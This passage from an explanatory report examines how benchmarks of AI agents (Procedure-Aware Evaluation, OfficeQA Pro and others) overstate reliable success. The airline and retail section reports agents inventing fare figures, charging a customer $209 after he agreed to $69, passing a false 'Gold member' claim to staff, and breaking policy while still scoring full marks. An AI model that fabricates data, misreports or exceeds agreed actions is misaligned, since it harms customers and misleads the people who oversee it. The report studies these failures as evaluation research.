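None of the comparisons checks the agent's action directly against the data. If the agent reads a price of 46,000 euros, pays 48,000 and reports the payment truthfully, it fails only if a written rule requires it to pay the agreed price.

### A 69-dollar upgrade that cost 209 dollars

In one airline run, a customer asked an agent using Mistral-Large-3 to move him from basic economy to economy. Without looking up any economy fares, the agent told him the old fare was $131 and the new one was an "estimated" $200. The customer agreed to pay the $69 difference from a gift card. The new fares came to $340, and the agent charged the card $209. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the final booking had the right cabin, passenger, bags and method of payment.

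The run fails on data faithfulness because no tool had returned the 200-dollar figure. It fails on policy compliance because the airline requires the customer to confirm the actual amount. It also fails to follow the customer's wishes.

Cao and colleagues count the 131 dollars as invented too, because the customer had originally paid 161. But 340 minus 131 is 209, the amount the system charged, so the agent may have had the old fare right. The extra 30 dollars could have paid for something other than the flights. It is a violation either way, because the customer never agreed to 209 dollars.

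False statements can also mislead the company's own staff. A customer on a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member, and GPT-5 opened her profile, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to an employee with a summary that began "Gold member". The database hadn't changed, so the run counted as a success, but the employee might have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

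### How many successes remain

Cao and colleagues tested three models, with four attempts at each task:

| Model and tasks | Success by the benchmark's score | Success with all six requirements | Successes that broke a requirement | Success on all four attempts, before and after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
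| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes broke at least one requirement. After these were excluded, no model succeeded on all four attempts at more than 24% of the tasks. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi before the exclusions but lower after them.

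GPT-5 met every requirement at least once in four attempts on 87% of the retail tasks, so it could usually do the work properly, but it didn't do so every time. It succeeded on all four attempts in 24% of tasks. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, that figure would be only 11% (0.58⁴), so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Some kinds of task are therefore much safer to hand over than others, and a company could look for them.

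A customer would have had few clues that anything was wrong. All three models got perfect scores for tone, and Mistral answered 98% to 99% of customers' questions.

The models also broke different requirements. In the airline runs, GPT-5's most common violations were actions and decisions that the policy ruled out, at 35% of its total. False or unsupported statements about policy made up 48% of Kimi's violations, and false statements about data and policy together made up 55% of Mistral's. Gates on tool calls could have stopped some of GPT-5's violations, but few of the false statements.

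### How far to trust these figures

GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. The researchers inspected all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and agreed with 94% to 95% of those verdicts. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's own airline figure only from 27% to 25%. The researchers also confirmed 89% of a wider sample of 150 reported errors.

But these checks covered only the errors that the judge reported, not those it missed. If GPT-5 overlooks the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, its own results would look too good, and checking the reported errors wouldn't reveal this. GPT-5's lead over the other two models is therefore less certain than the finding that all three often broke the rules. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

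The term "corrupt success" also covers faults that differ widely in severity. Charging a customer three times the agreed amount counts the same as unnecessarily transferring them to a human. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which would suit a payments office better, though someone would have to choose the weights.

Some of the faults are in the benchmark. In one task, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel her ticket, which the rules didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change it or add insurance, then offered her a new one for $186. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't book the flight. It received full marks because the database hadn't changed. If it had booked the flight, which the airline's policy allows, the benchmark would have failed it.

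The judge also marked the missing booking as a broken promise. The run still broke a requirement, because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer after she had refused. But the simulation also ended the conversation too soon in four of Mistral's 14 failures of execution consistency.

The method also examines only what an agent says and does, so it can't detect an agent that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. It treats whatever a tool returns as true, so if a tool misreads a price in a scanned contract, an agent that repeats the wrong price passes the data comparison.

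### Finding, reading and calculating

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find the right number in a large archive. The researchers, from the data company Databricks, used almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins, which contain over 26 million numbers across 89,000 pages. The older issues are scans of printed pages.

The benchmark has 133 questions. One requires fitting a straight line to federal income tax receipts from 1929 to 1942 and rounding the slope and intercept to three decimal places. About a fifth of the questions also need a figure from the internet, such as an exchange rate.

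Nearly all the answers are numbers, so a program can mark them without a model judge. If *y* is the correct value and *ŷ* the agent's answer, the error is

|(*ŷ* − *y*) / *y*| × 100%.

The main score allows no error at all. If the answer is 543 million, 543.1 million is wrong.

Without any documents, the models answered fewer than 5% of the questions. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues then gave agents either the whole archive or only the pages they needed. They supplied each as original PDF files and as text that Databricks' own software had extracted:

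| Agent's model | Whole archive, PDF | Right pages, PDF | Whole archive, text | Right pages, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 60.9% | 54.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 54.9% | 56.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 39.1% | 29.3% | 46.6% |
| Average | 34.1% | 51.6% | 46.6% | 59.7% |

These scores are from March 2026. In a separate test of ten models with a custom agent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 57.1% on the extracted text of the whole archive. Newer models could score much higher.

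The table shows roughly where the agents failed. Supplying the right pages raised the average by 17.5 points, so finding them was a large part of the difficulty. Supplying extracted text raised it by 12.5 points, mostly by preventing errors in reading scanned tables. The two gains overlap because text is also easier to search than scans. With both, the agents still failed on about 40% of the questions, mostly because of errors in the calculation or its final precision.

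The retrieval errors often involved revised figures. The Treasury, for example, might publish a preliminary number in September and correct it in December. Agents tended to take the first plausible number they found, even when the instructions asked for the most recent one. When forced to look for revisions, they searched repeatedly until they lost track of results they had already confirmed, then used approximations instead. An invoice agent could have the same trouble determining which of several contract versions is in force.

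Agents misread digits in old scans and lost rows, columns or footnotes. The extracted text had such errors too. A citation check that compared the agent's answer with this faulty text would miss them, so for large payments someone should compare the price with an image of the original page.

In calculations, agents rounded too early or used the wrong formula, such as sample variance where the question required population variance. They also confused similar quantities. In the invoice example, the equivalent mistake would be comparing a pre-tax contract price with an invoice total that includes tax.

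The agents' scores are low, but people scored lower in a small comparison. Three people who had helped write questions for the benchmark answered 30 questions that they hadn't written or reviewed, drawn from a larger set that included easier ones. Using the whole archive, they got 34.6% right, compared with an average of 50.0% for the three agents, and took about twice as long. Given the right pages, they got 51.1% right, compared with 71.1% for the agents. The three people weren't Treasury specialists, who would probably know which table to open.

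The questions are also hard by design, because the researchers removed 113 that agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 had both answered correctly. Databricks sells the extraction software that performed best. The custom agent averaged 50.4% with text from that software, compared with 38.4% and 31.1% with text from two competing programs. The general finding that extraction matters seems safe, but a company should try several programs on its own documents before choosing one.

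*OfficeQA Pro* scores the answer but doesn't check which page it came from. An exact number is hard to guess, but the researchers acknowledge that newer models can answer some of the questions from memory. A correct answer is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the agent used the archive.

Scores were low on other office work too. *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on long tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In January 2026 the best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of them on the first attempt. A completion rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because it never found the evidence or because it misused it.

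### A customer-service system in use

Benchmarks test agents in simulations or on fixed sets of questions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a system that answers real customers and combines several safeguards from earlier sections. It works like this:

1. A language model identifies what the customer wants and rewrites the question for a search.

2. One program searches a collection of approved answers. At the same time, another reads the account details it has permission to see and finds the business rules that apply.

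3. The software puts the answers and rules into a common format. Each item has an identifier, a record of where it came from and a list of permitted responses.

4. A language model chooses an approved answer, asks the customer for more information, or passes the conversation to a person.

5. Ordinary code limits how often the system may ask for more information and when a person must take over.

Wu and colleagues used the traces to find where the system went wrong. For 309 past questions, the search included the right answer in its top 50 results 96.8% of the time, but the ranking program put it first only 56.3% of the time. Replacing the language model changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point. The main fault was in the ranking, so paying for a larger model would have gained almost nothing.

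In a test on 200 conversations that had been set aside, a better-trained ranking program put the right answer first in 79.2% of cases, up from 69.4%. The share of conversations handled correctly rose only from 86.5% to 88.5%, a difference of about four conversations that could be due to chance. Training the model that makes the final choice, while keeping the old ranking program, raised the share to 90.5%.

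After launch, reviewers judged 89.52% of the new system's conversations accurate, compared with 79.00% for an older system that only searched for answers, so the new system's error rate was about half the old one's. This is the most useful result in the paper because it comes from real work. But the reviewers used a separate sample of conversations for each system, so differences between the customers might explain part of the gap. The new system also changed several things at once, and the comparison can't show which of them helped.

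All these figures come from the system's developers, who measured search, ranking, the choice of answer and the accuracy of whole conversations. They say their evaluation doesn't fully cover the business rules, the system's actions or the effects on the business. The safeguards closest to a payment gate are therefore among the least tested parts of the system.

### Drafting reports of suspicious activity

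Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that may involve crime, and an invented fact in such a report could harm an innocent customer. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* presents a design for agents that draft these reports. The facts come from a knowledge graph, a database of people, accounts and the links between them. Each draft goes through two layers of checks, and a person reviews the work. Engineers test each new version of the software on cases with known answers before releasing it.

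The article's summary promises "zero-hallucination compliance" but gives no error rate to support it. Even a sample of drafts with no errors could not show that the error rate is zero, only that it is probably below some limit. InfoQ's *Engineering on Shifting Ground* describes the work as a capstone, the final project in a course for AI engineers. The work is best read as a plan that a bank could test.

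Adding more checks can also reduce the number of reports that get through. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes an experiment with six layers of checks. Voting among several answers and asking a model to correct itself withheld doubtful records but didn't recover accuracy. Replacing generated text with fixed lookups improved reliability more.

Suppose an agent processes 100 invoices and gets 90 right. A check then withholds eight of the ten wrong results and five of the right ones. Of the 87 results that remain, 85 are right, so accuracy rises from 90% to 97.7%. But the office now has five fewer correct results, and someone has to deal with 13 invoices by hand. Suppliers should report both the accuracy and the number of cases the system completes.

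### Requirements that the scores leave out

A decision that a business can defend has to meet the seven requirements set out for the invoice at the start. Neither of the two main tests covers all of them:

| Requirement | Procedure-Aware Evaluation | *OfficeQA Pro* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may rely on the source | No, it accepts every tool result | Partly, since some answers depend on the latest revision |
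| The source supports the claim | Yes | Only through the final answer |
| The evidence is sufficient | Only where a written rule requires a check | Only through the final answer |
| The link to the source survives later steps | Partly, since it can catch a false hand-off | No |
| The action is permitted | Yes | No, the agents take no actions |
| The final account is true | Yes | Only for the number itself |
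| An outsider can check the decision | No | No |

Other tests each fill one of the gaps. Sheng and colleagues planted misleading claims to see which sources agents would rely on, Lin and colleagues measured whether agents had enough evidence before acting, and OverclaimBench compared agents' reports with the files the agents had read. A company can't combine these scores into one, because they come from different tasks and models. An agent that passes each test 90% of the time might fail all three on the same invoices, or it might fail each test on different invoices.

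Two requirements still lack a good test. One is a lasting link between a claim and its source, for which Wang and colleagues found no complete benchmark. The other is checking by an outsider, which LEDGER's developers didn't measure.

A payments office could run a small test of both on copies of its own records. It would put a superseded contract in the archive and let the agent process one invoice. A month later it would send a second invoice from the same supplier, so that any wrong price in the agent's memory could affect the payment. An auditor who doesn't know about the old contract would then try to trace the wrong price back to it using the records.
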